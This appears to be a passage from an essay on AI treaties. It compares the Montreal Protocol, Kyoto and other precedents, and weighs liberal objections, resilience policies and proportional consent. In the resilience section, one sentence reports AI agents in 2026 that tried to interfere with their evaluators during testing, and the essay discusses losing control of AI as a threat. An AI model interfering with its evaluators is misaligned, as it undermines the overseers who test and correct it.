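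Suppose that one state in the two-state game wins 10 units and the other loses 5 when both race. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects to gain 2.5 units before counting the risk of catastrophe. At a 4% risk, both expect to lose 1.5 units overall and prefer a treaty. If one state then learns that it has a 90% chance of winning, it expects to gain 4.5 units at the same risk and refuses to sign.

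This does not contradict the threshold experiments, because uncertainty about who will win is different from uncertainty about how close the danger is. Roussel and colleagues similarly expect that states would be more willing to pause if they were less sure of their relative positions, though the researchers' model does not include this effect. An AI treaty could therefore benefit if states knew more about the danger and less about who is ahead.

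The United States and China already have some idea of who is ahead. U.S. officials may think an American lead of 6–12 months is large enough to protect. But a treaty meant to last for decades would cover technologies that neither government can foresee, and a new training method could reverse the lead. Inspections would reduce uncertainty about the danger and about who is ahead, and a state that learned it was winning might want to leave the treaty. Negotiators therefore have reason to settle the obligations, and any sharing of the benefits, before inspections begin.

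## Treaties made while the science was disputed

Governments have sometimes accepted binding limits on a technology before scientists had proved it dangerous. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, which supporters of an AI treaty can cite as a precedent. In the 1990s, many of the same governments negotiated over climate change, also amid scientific dispute, and achieved much less. Comparing the two helps show how much disagreement among experts hinders a treaty.

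### The ozone layer before 1987

A layer of ozone, a form of oxygen, absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise cause skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) threatened this layer by drifting into the upper atmosphere, breaking down and releasing chlorine, which would destroy ozone. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable.

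An executive at DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told a US Senate panel that the hypothesis that they damaged the ozone layer was "purely speculative". American consumers more than halved their purchases of aerosol sprays anyway, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) recounts that European governments thought the evidence too weak to justify the expense. Britain, whose chemical company ICI was a major exporter of CFCs, was among the most reluctant.

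States signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. It committed them to research, monitoring and cooperation. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that it contained no controls on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. The "ozone hole" alarmed the public, and formal negotiations on limits began in December 1986.

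The theory was still unproven when governments signed the Montreal Protocol the following September. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, described the evidence at the time to the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005). Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. The available readings of ultraviolet radiation at ground level had fallen. Computer models gave varying and sometimes contradictory forecasts, and none had predicted the Antarctic hole. Most scientists considered the hole an anomaly that might have natural causes.

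But these experts were less divided than today's experts on AI. About 150 scientists from several countries had concluded in a joint assessment that continued growth in CFC use would cause large losses of ozone. They mainly lacked proof that the damage had begun and a reliable estimate of its size. AI experts also disagree about whether the feared chain of events could happen at all.

### The American decision

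The main opponents abroad were the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union. In Washington, Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led a group of officials who questioned the science and the cost. According to Benedick, some of them suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses.

In May 1987 the president's Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical, sent the cabinet a cost-benefit analysis that was first published in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). The council estimated that freezing CFC use and then cutting it by 20% would prevent 992,900 American deaths, with benefits about 100 times the costs. A further cut of 30% would prevent another 78,700 deaths and also appeared worthwhile.

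The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made its own estimates, which Sunstein reproduces:

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States, 1985 dollars | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States, 1985 dollars | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

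Suppose the benefits would be as large as the EPA thought if Molina and Rowland were right, and zero if they were wrong. The treaty was then worth signing for the United States if their theory had more than a 0.6% chance of being correct ($21 billion divided by $3,575 billion), so even an official who thought the chemists were almost certainly mistaken could have supported it. The United States acting alone was worthwhile if that chance was above 1.5%, although this would have saved almost none of the ozone by 2100.

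On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary that he did not "have the answers". By 24 June he had approved every position the State Department and the EPA supported. Sunstein thinks the cost-benefit analysis was decisive, but the evidence is mixed. Benedick gave much of the credit to private lobbying by the secretary of state, George Shultz, and the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the president's conservative advisers. Shultz had also warned that without a treaty the courts would probably force the EPA to restrict American companies alone. The companies therefore had a reason to want their foreign competitors bound too.

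### What the parties accepted

The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces the original terms. Industrial countries had to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. The 50% cut was a compromise between an American proposal for 95% and a European one for a freeze. It would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, decided to stop it. Governments with doubts therefore had to win a vote to prevent the cut.

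The protocol also required expert panels to review the science, technology and economics at least every four years. If governments could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of consumption could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, even for parties that had voted against the change. AI negotiators might use an opt-out to reassure sceptical states, but that would be a weaker form of flexibility because those states could exempt themselves from tighter limits.

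The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with states that did not join. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from those states within a year, and later had to stop importing products containing CFCs from them as well. A meeting of the parties could exempt a country that obeyed the limits without joining.

Developing countries with low consumption could delay the controls for ten years. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem", and India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90% of its CFCs. Richer states later created a fund to help poorer ones change technology. Sunstein puts its initial resources at $400 million.

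### Proof and tighter limits

About two weeks after the Montreal Protocol was signed, an Antarctic expedition announced preliminary findings of high chlorine levels and the worst seasonal loss of ozone yet. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs and halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, were responsible for the Antarctic ozone hole. It also found small but significant losses over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. The protocol did not enter into force until January 1989, so governments had much of this evidence when they ratified it, though not when they negotiated it.

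The new findings also showed that the 1987 limits were too weak. The UN Environment Programme's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), prepared for the first review of the treaty, estimated that even if every country complied, the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double or triple during the next century. Chlorine was already at about three parts per billion, and the Antarctic ozone losses had begun at roughly 1.5 to 2. Restoring the ozone there would require a complete phase-out of CFCs and several other chemicals.

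A government that had waited for clear early warnings of ozone loss would not have received them. Chlorine levels over Antarctica had tripled with no visible effect on ozone before ozone levels suddenly collapsed. American and Japanese satellites had recorded the low readings, but their computers automatically rejected them because they were so far outside what the models predicted.

In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end the production and use of several CFCs, with a target date of 2000. Over the years, they extended the controls from eight chemicals to more than 90. The current text, in UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, also covers hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but do not destroy ozone. By the time Sunstein wrote, emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%.

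Substitutes made this much easier, though accounts differ on when they became available. Sunstein thinks American producers dropped their opposition in 1986 because they had made progress towards replacements and saw a chance to beat foreign rivals. Benedick stresses that the 1987 targets were beyond the best technology of the day, and that the certainty of a shrinking CFC market made research into substitutes profitable. Both accounts are plausible, because a company needs some prospect of a substitute before it accepts a limit but won't spend heavily on developing one until the limit is firm. AT&T soon found it could clean circuit boards with a product made from citrus fruit. By 1989 UNEP's experts thought the world could cut use of the five CFCs by 95–98% by 2000. The final cost was lower than governments had expected.

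### Climate change

The climate negotiations began in a similar way, with a framework treaty that contained no firm limits. The United States ratified the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992 after successfully opposing numerical targets. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries agreed to cut their combined greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012, with a target of 7% below for the United States. President Clinton's administration signed the treaty but never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

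Five months before the Kyoto meeting, the US Senate passed *S. Res. 98* (1997) by 95–0. The resolution opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would limit rich countries' emissions without new limits on developing countries in the same period. Its stated reasons were about jobs, trade, energy prices and the rapid growth of emissions in poorer countries, not doubts about the science.

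Scientific doubt was nevertheless prominent in the debate. In the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), Chuck Hagel, one of the resolution's two main sponsors, said the scientific community had not come close to establishing that there was a problem, and cited satellite data that appeared to show slight cooling. Researchers later found errors in those data, and the corrected record shows warming. Hagel also argued that the proposed terms were costly and unfair, and warned that factories would move to countries without limits. Senators who accepted the science could vote for the resolution alongside those who did not, because both could object to the proposed terms.

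Governments' positions seem to have depended more on cost than on doubt about the science. European governments had accused the Americans of scaremongering about ozone and wanted to wait for more evidence, but they supported limits on greenhouse gases. The United States wanted to act on ozone but opposed limits on greenhouse gases. Both sides demanded stronger proof when action would be expensive for them.

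Kyoto would have been expensive for the United States. Sunstein cites an estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that the treaty would cost the country about $325 billion if industrial countries could trade emission permits, and $852 billion without effective trading. Other studies gave much lower or higher figures. Many countries had accepted easier targets. Russia promised only to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, but they had already fallen 30% below that because its economy had shrunk. German emissions were already down by 10%, largely because industry had collapsed in the former East Germany.

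Unequal obligations alone do not explain the Senate's opposition. The Senate had unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol, even though it gave developing countries extra time and so would have failed the test in the 1997 resolution. Exempting developing countries was harder to accept for greenhouse gases because compliance was costly and those countries would soon account for much of the problem. Kyoto also lacked Montreal's trade penalties against countries that did not join.

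Daniel Magraw, commenting on a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, objected that its comparison of ozone and climate plays down their differences and relies too heavily on cost-benefit analysis. Fossil fuels were far more important to the world economy than CFCs, and the companies that sold them had no easy replacement to market. These differences are a good reason not to treat the two treaties as a controlled experiment, but they also support the view that governments tolerate scientific uncertainty more easily when a remedy is cheap.

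### Technologies that barely existed

States have also restricted techniques before anybody knew whether they would work. From 1967 to 1972 the United States seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to try to wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. The results were doubtful, but the programme raised fears that armies might one day cause floods, earthquakes or tidal waves. In 1977, during a thaw in the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention that bans hostile uses of environmental modification with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects".

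The ban required little of them, because neither had a useful weapon to give up. It also did not restrict peaceful research. Mexico was among the countries that objected to the treaty's threshold, which seemed to allow smaller attacks. Complaints go to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto. No state is known to have broken the convention, but this may be only because the weapons never became practical.

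Marine geoengineering is a more recent case. Some scientists and companies hoped to slow global warming by adding iron to the sea, which makes plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. After about a dozen experiments, it was still unclear how much carbon would stay in the deep ocean or what the iron would do to marine life. In 2008 the parties to the treaties on dumping waste at sea made a non-binding agreement that only legitimate scientific research should go ahead. In 2012 a private project released roughly 100 tonnes of iron compounds off Canada's west coast.

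The following year the parties to the London Protocol, the newer of the two dumping treaties, adopted a binding amendment. It would prohibit ocean fertilisation except for approved research and allow governments to add other techniques to the list of those restricted. But it takes effect only after two-thirds of the parties accept it, and more than a decade later only a handful had. Governments had agreed on the text fairly easily, but few felt much urgency about a technique that hardly anybody was using.

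Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, are much closer to ordinary military use. On 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of discussion, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, wanted to start negotiating rules at once. The conference works by consensus, so any one state could block this. According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. The final text does not settle whether the rules will be binding.

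The dispute in Geneva is partly about how reliable the weapons will be, but the states that resist binding rules also expect to gain from having the weapons.

| Case | Evidence when states agreed | Main opposition | Cost and substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1987 | Shared theory, little measured damage | European Community, Japan, Soviet Union, some US officials | Low cost, substitutes in prospect | Binding cuts, then a phase-out |
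| Climate, 1997 | Broad concern, disputed size and human share | US Senate, energy users, developing countries | High cost, few cheap substitutes | Binding targets for some, without the United States |
| Environmental modification, 1977 | Weak evidence that the weapons would work | States that wanted a wider ban | Very low cost, other weapons available | Binding ban above a threshold |
| Marine geoengineering, 2013 | A few small experiments | Little open opposition, slow ratification | Low cost, other ways to cut carbon | Binding amendment not in force |
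| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | Early military use, disputed reliability | United States, Russia, Israel | High military cost, weapons under human control available | Drafting, with legal force undecided |

### How far AI resembles these cases

A modest AI treaty would resemble the Montreal Protocol more closely than an ambitious one would. If the EPA was right about the science, the protocol's benefits to the United States were 170 times its costs. On the illustrative figures for the three AI policies, if catastrophe were otherwise certain, monitoring would prevent a loss of 300 units at a cost of 2, a ratio of 150. The ratio for a halt would be only about 27, and it would fall to about five if the halt delayed cures that would have saved everybody who died during a 20-year wait. Montreal is a fair precedent for signing a low-cost agreement despite expert doubt. It gives much weaker support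 to a halt, which would resemble Kyoto in its cost and would require more confidence that the danger is real.

Refrigerators worked much the same after manufacturers replaced CFCs. No substitute would provide everything that supporters expect of superintelligence, though existing models and specialised AI systems might provide some of it. A treaty could also encourage companies to develop safer AI, as the Montreal Protocol encouraged them to develop new chemicals. But researchers have no test for whether a highly capable AI system will stay under control that is as trusted as the ones chemists used to measure, within a few years, whether a replacement cooled a refrigerator and how much ozone it destroyed.

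The United States gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country cut them, so it was not in a race and had little reason to cheat on the ozone treaty. In the two-state AI race, by contrast, a state that puts the risk of catastrophe at between 5% and 10% wants a mutual halt but would gain by secretly breaking it. The environmental modification convention shows that military rivals can agree to renounce a weapon, but in that case both sides thought the weapon was nearly worthless. If they had expected it to decide the next war, they would probably have behaved more like the states that resisted binding rules in Geneva. Governments might find it easiest to restrict a form of AI before it has proved its military value, but many already expect advanced AI to be extremely valuable.

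The Montreal Protocol's 1987 limits were far too weak, but its parties could strengthen them in London in 1990 because ozone loss was gradual enough for people to measure it, survive it and respond. Countries could take the same approach to AI by starting with a monitoring agreement and tightening it later. That is sensible if the first serious failures are limited, but if the first clear proof of danger is a system that nobody can stop, it will be too late to strengthen the rules.

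### Treaties that were never signed

Any list of treaties made while the science was disputed over-represents successful negotiations, because failed ones rarely produce a well-known text. Suppose governments had discussed binding limits on 40 disputed dangers and signed treaties on five. A historian who studied only those five would find no case in which disagreement prevented a treaty, although it might have prevented 35. Including the marine amendment and the autonomous weapons talks reduces this bias a little, but the five cases here are not a random sample.

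A good record of compliance with a treaty does not show that the same states would obey a rule that went strongly against their interests, because states are more likely to sign obligations they already intend to meet. Many countries cut their CFC emissions earlier and further than the Montreal Protocol required. Some may have done so because they expected the treaty, but others would probably have acted without it.

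The Montreal Protocol also looks good in hindsight, since the chemists turned out to be right. The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 looks less impressive. It lets countries refuse imports of genetically modified organisms without scientific certainty that they are harmful, and most of the damage that critics of these crops feared has not appeared. These outcomes do not prove that Reagan was wise to support the Montreal Protocol or that the Cartagena Protocol was unwise. A fair judgement of either decision has to use the odds and costs that governments could reasonably have estimated when they signed.

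## The objection that disagreement makes costly obligations illegitimate

A government could conclude that a treaty is prudent and still have no right to impose it. States carry out treaties through domestic law, enforced by fines and prison sentences, and some of the people who would have to obey think the danger is imaginary. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Normal Tech essay that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", so a policymaker who acts on a forecaster's probability must be able to explain it to the public. Their example is restricting open models, which anybody can download and modify. People who benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a speculative future risk.

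Set out in full, the argument runs:

- A state may coerce people only if it can justify the coercion to them.
- Informed people can reasonably reject the estimates behind an AI treaty.
- The treaty would burden them heavily and unequally.
- The treaty is therefore illegitimate, even if its expected value is positive.

### Justifying coercion to everybody

The demand for justification comes mainly from John Rawls. He thought that people who reason freely will always disagree about fundamental values, and that citizens may use political power over one another only for reasons they sincerely believe others could reasonably accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* states the general principle that a coercive law is justified only if every member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. Most theorists require reasons that citizens share or can at least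 assess by common standards. A minority, including Gerald Gaus, allow each citizen to have a different reason.

In *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*, Gaus (2010) accepts a law only if each member of the public believes that, compared with having no law, its benefits exceed its costs, including the cost of coercion. Suppose the five members of the expert panel were citizens applying this test to the three policies. The one who puts the risk at 0.1% could veto monitoring, because they expect it to prevent a loss of 0.3 units at a cost of 2. Either that citizen or the one who puts the risk at 1% could veto the halt, although it has the best expected value at the panel's mean risk estimate.

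Gaus allows citizens to accept the same rule for different reasons, so monitoring could still be justified to everyone. If incident reports also saved at least 1.7 units by preventing ordinary accidents, even the most sceptical citizen would gain from the agreement. A halt would need side benefits of 29.2 units to persuade the same person.

Few philosophers would let an actual citizen's refusal decide whether an obligation is legitimate, because people also refuse out of selfishness or confusion. They ask instead what citizens would accept if they were well informed and reasoned well. For AI, the answer depends on how well informed these imaginary citizens are. Fully informed citizens might all know whether a catastrophe was coming, but no government can find out what they would say. If they had only adequate information, they would probably go on disagreeing, as the sceptics and the concerned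 specialists did after eight weeks of debate in 2023.

Theorists also disagree about which laws need this kind of justification. Rawls applied the requirement only to constitutional essentials and basic questions of justice. On his view, an ordinary majority could probably require companies to report AI incidents. The research restrictions in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues might need more than majority support, because they could limit what scientists may study and publish. Gaus applies the requirement to laws in general. The philosopher James Boettcher criticises the strong presumption against coercion in theories like this one, under which a single qualified citizen's reason can be enough to defeat a law. His criticism seems right about incident reporting, because a rule that lets one person in five block such a light duty would also block many limits on pollution.

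### Whether people can reasonably reject the estimates

Experts disagree so widely that a citizen can reject almost any estimate of the risk and still find experts who agree with them. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

But someone can reject an estimate of the risk without having grounds to reject a treaty. On the panel's figures, a citizen who refuses monitoring because it isn't worth the cost must believe that the risk is below 0.67%, which is also an estimate. A government could therefore defend monitoring by saying that nobody has shown the risk to be that low, though Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the burden of proof lies with the government.

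Narayanan and Kapoor also discount the danger because they consider catastrophic alignment failures a "speculative" risk. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, uses that term for a risk that further research could show is really zero. The asteroid YR4 posed such a risk. Early that year, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements ruled out an impact. A 10% risk of nuclear war is different because it mostly reflects events that have not happened yet.

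The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to classifying some risks as speculative and then giving them low priority. The asteroid example supports this objection, since a measurement that could have ruled out an impact could also have shown that one was certain. Uncertainty about a risk is a good reason to fund research, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want, but it does not show what the research will find.

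The demand for justification has already affected legislation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom and several members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill partly because nobody had observed the harms it was meant to prevent. Newsom vetoed the bill. Narayanan and Kapoor say that some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but that many of the scholars who opposed the bill thought the government was exceeding its authority. If a legislature ignores such people, its law may not last.

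### The risk that inaction imposes

Building advanced AI also imposes its risks on people who reject it. A citizen who puts the risk of catastrophe at 60% has not agreed to let companies take that risk, and many experts would recognise the citizen's reasons for objecting. According to Reed, Irving thinks that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be able to slow frontier development substantially. If so, those few people are now exposing everyone else to whatever danger there is.

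On the panel's figures, the most worried citizen expects to be 450 units worse off without a treaty than with a halt, while the most sceptical expects to be 29.2 units worse off with the halt. Looking only at the sceptic's complaint would ignore the worried citizen's, which is much larger going by each person's own estimate.

Defenders of the objection reply that liberty is the normal condition and that coercion needs special justification. The philosopher Stanley Benn put the burden on "the interferer, not on the person interfered with". Defenders can add that a state, unlike a company, claims authority over its citizens and acts in their name. Private people also impose small risks on one another all the time, and nobody could drive to work if every pedestrian had to consent first.

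Benn's rule does not determine who is interfering with whom. A company that builds a machine that might kill its neighbours is arguably interfering with them. Driving is a poor comparison, because its risks are small and well measured, most people both create and bear them, and insurers pay the victims. The law also forbids drunk driving before anybody is hurt, although an AI developer, unlike a drunk driver, can reasonably dispute the evidence of danger.

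Governments are also involved in AI development. They approve data centres and protect companies' property, and the American government wants its own developers to stay ahead of China's. A government that encourages a race cannot easily describe its dangers as purely private.

The symmetry between coercion and risk therefore undermines the idea that doing nothing needs no defence, but it does not show that a treaty is legitimate. If a treaty and doing nothing both needed everybody's acceptance, neither would get it, so citizens would need a fair procedure, such as a vote, to choose between them.

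### State consent and public opinion

A treaty generally binds only the states that accept it, but this does not fully answer the objection, because a government gives that consent on behalf of its citizens. A parliament can ratify a treaty that a large minority of voters rejects, and some governments never ask their citizens at all. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, members could even pressure states that had refused to join.

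Most theories of public justification cover only the members of one state, but an AI catastrophe would cross borders. A Kenyan has no vote on whether an American company trains a dangerous model, or on whether the US Senate ratifies a treaty to stop it. Consent between states leaves open whether the obligations can be justified to citizens who disagree, and it leaves out people whose governments have little influence.

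In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of governments and AI companies. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which every hunter prefers to catch a stag together but will chase a hare if the others seem likely to leave. On this view, the racers mainly need verification and a witness they all trust, so a slowdown would require much less coercion than the objection assumes.

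The stag hunt comparison works for states that fear a catastrophe enough to prefer mutual restraint. A state that puts the risk at 1% would rather keep racing. An assembly might still make a treaty more legitimate, because its members would have no stake in the race and would have time to study the evidence. But someone would have to choose its expert advisers, and LeCun's allies would give it very different advice from Irving's.

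Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. It also found that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 59% held both views. These people might support a treaty that bound the United States and China equally but oppose one that gave up the American lead.

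The British public is more worried about AI than AI researchers are. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers they surveyed with respondents to a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. About 28% of the public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, against 9% of researchers. More than a third of the public, but under 1% of researchers, saw no way AI could improve people's lives. Both groups still chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. A government could defend incident reporting to both groups by pointing to these harms, without mentioning extinction.

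None of these questions asked about a halt, foreign inspectors or a ceiling on computing power. Opinion may also shift as campaigners spend more. SpaceWar reported that the Future of Life Institute was running an $8 million advertising campaign aimed at voters in five American states. Even a stable majority of 80% would not satisfy Gaus, since one adult in five would remain unpersuaded.

### Burdens that do not depend on the risk

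Some of a treaty's burdens, most clearly surveillance, would be the same whether the risk was 60% or zero. Officials enforcing a limit on training would have to know who owns powerful chips and how they use them, and they would have to watch more people each year as algorithms improved. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, a training run that costs $10 million today would cost about $14,000 in six years. By then, inspectors who began with a few large companies would also have to watch small firms and hobbyists.

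In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor ask advocates of restrictions where they would stop, and whether they would ban open models, require approval for every release, or prevent researchers from moving between countries. Drafters of a treaty can answer by writing limits on enforcement into its text, though the treaty would have to allow for the falling cost of training.

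Governments have given up such powers in some cases and kept them in others. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions later removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. By contrast, terrorism after the invention of dynamite contributed to a lasting expansion of government surveillance.

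Restrictions could also concentrate power. If only a few licensed companies may build advanced models, they face less competition, and only their researchers have the access needed for much safety work. A flaw in one widely used model could affect everybody at once, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses technology leaders of promoting the idea that only they can keep humanity safe from what they build. If companies help write a treaty, its safety rules may also exclude their rivals.

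But an AI race can also concentrate power. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four others to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade. They want time to solve several problems, including the concentration of power in countries and companies. In a survey of researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, 3.9% named concentrated power as their main worry about AI and 3.8% named inequality, both slightly more than named existential risk. A treaty could spread power or concentrate it, depending on who controls the systems it permits.

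Poorer countries could lose most from a badly designed halt. The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, which would favour the countries whose companies own them. It would also give the United States and China the first seats on its council. A country with few doctors and teachers has much to gain from better AI, but under a halt it might have to buy whatever was available on terms set abroad. If development continues, the same country might get better and cheaper AI, but it would share the danger without any say over it.

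Surveys provide little evidence of how experts in these countries see the choice. About 17% of the respondents in O'Donovan and colleagues' study worked in low- and middle-income countries, and 60% of those named China or India, so only about 7% of the sample came from the rest of the developing world. Negotiators could reduce the unfairness by guaranteeing poorer countries votes on the treaty's council and access to existing models.

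Irving doubts that a pause would stop economic growth, because people have not fully adopted current models and could spend years learning to use them better. This makes a short pause easier to justify, but better use of current models would do little for a patient waiting for a cure that those models cannot find.

The expected-value calculation can include all of these costs. If surveillance and concentrated power added 20 units to the cost of a halt, the probability of catastrophe above which a halt is better than monitoring would rise from 5.6% to 9.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can put a number on the violation of a basic liberal principle. They have a point, but a government that refused ever to weigh liberty against lives would also have to reject quarantine during an epidemic.

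### The resilience alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. *AI as Normal Technology* describes four kinds of measures:

- protecting institutions that AI could weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets;
- building expertise in government, funding research on risks, requiring transparency and increasing international cooperation;
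- creating early-warning systems, requiring reports of harmful incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences against known dangers;
- promoting competition, open models and a variety of regulators.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that its first three groups of measures would help whatever happens to AI. It concedes that open models and competition might make a superintelligent system harder to control, but cautiously recommends them for now. It also argues that governments cannot just compromise between the two camps, because keeping AI in a few hands might contain a superintelligence but make society more vulnerable to ordinary misuse, and spreading it widely might do the reverse.

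Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay applies resilience to crime and terrorism. People made computers safer by paying for reports of security flaws and repairing software faster, without restricting access to the internet. Governments could protect hospitals and power grids in the same way, and could screen orders for synthetic DNA to make biological attacks harder, with or without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and that the American government is bad at this. They think this difficulty is why a single restriction on a few companies looks so attractive.

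The people most worried about AI accept much of this programme. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor joined Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who expect far faster change. Both sides supported independent audits during and after training, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They agreed that alignment is unsolved and that improving AI rapidly in secret would be dangerous.

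This agreement makes it possible to say roughly which commitments are worth having even if the danger is remote:

| Commitment | Value if catastrophe is very unlikely | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Helps to prevent ordinary accidents and attacks | Some loss of commercial secrecy |
| Mandatory testing | Finds faults that harm users | A power to block releases works like a licence |
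| Verified capability thresholds | Inspections give early warning of misuse | The agreed response may restrict useful models |
| Limits on computing power | Little | Surveillance and less competition |
| Prohibition of superintelligence | Little | Enforcement would affect ordinary AI research |

Incident reporting easily survives this objection, and so does testing if evaluators publish their findings and leave release decisions to someone else. Narayanan and Kapoor would find it harder to accept a rule that forbids release without approval, because they regard licences for powerful AI as a form of nonproliferation, an attempt to limit who can obtain it. Only part of the monitoring agreement would therefore survive. They think superintelligence is impossible or incoherent, depending on the definition, so they should not mind a ban on it in itself, but they would object to the effect of inspections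 on other people's work.

Critics think resilience fails in the case that worries them most, because a society can recover from a cyberattack on its hospitals but not from permanently losing control of AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But the agents that tried to interfere with their evaluators in 2026 were still being tested, which suggests that some dangers can begin before deployment.

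Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. This admission weakens the case for pursuing open models while waiting for evidence. They advise governments to be ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes the ability to make AI safe, the ability to evaluate its risks and the ability to restrain development when safety requires it. Resilience policies improve evaluation and may contribute to safety, but they do little to help governments stop a company if an evaluation shows that its AI is dangerous. A country that relied on these policies alone might discover the danger and be unable to act.

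### Agreement in proportion to the burden

A more moderate view is that policies that impose greater burdens should require wider agreement. A simple majority might be enough for incident reporting, while a halt lasting decades would need much wider support and special protection for those who would lose most. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay similarly sets a higher bar for policies that apply before any harm has appeared, restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypass normal democratic procedures.

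A halt would certainly be precautionary, but it would not bypass democracy if parliaments ratified it after open debate. Whether it restricted the wrong people would depend on the danger it was meant to prevent. A developer is only indirectly responsible if terrorists misuse its model, but it is the obvious party to restrict if the fear is that the model itself will escape control.

The US Constitution already requires wide support for treaties, since two-thirds of the senators present must approve them. But this rule depends on a commitment's legal form, not its burden, so a treaty on incident reports needs the same two-thirds vote as a treaty to halt AI.

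On the expert panel, four of the five members prefer monitoring to no commitment, and three prefer a halt to no commitment. A two-thirds rule would therefore approve monitoring and reject the halt. If companies instead needed two-thirds support to continue without a halt, they would also fall short, with only two votes. The proportional view gives a clear answer on monitoring, but the result on the halt depends on which side needs the two-thirds majority, which returns to the dispute about liberty and imposed risk.

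Governments could also evade the rule by taking small steps. If a simple majority could halve the ceiling on training each year, the ceiling would fall to about a thousandth of its original level in ten years, even though no single vote had approved a cut that large. To prevent this, legislators would have to judge the total burden since the treaty began.

Waiting for wide agreement is risky too, because it may come only after a disaster. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act before another warning shot. Someone who accepts the proportional view could answer that a short halt needs less support than a long one because it is a lighter burden. A treaty might let a simple majority stop the largest training runs for 90 days but require two-thirds to extend the halt. It would also have to prevent governments from avoiding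 the two-thirds vote by letting a halt lapse for a day and then declaring a new one.
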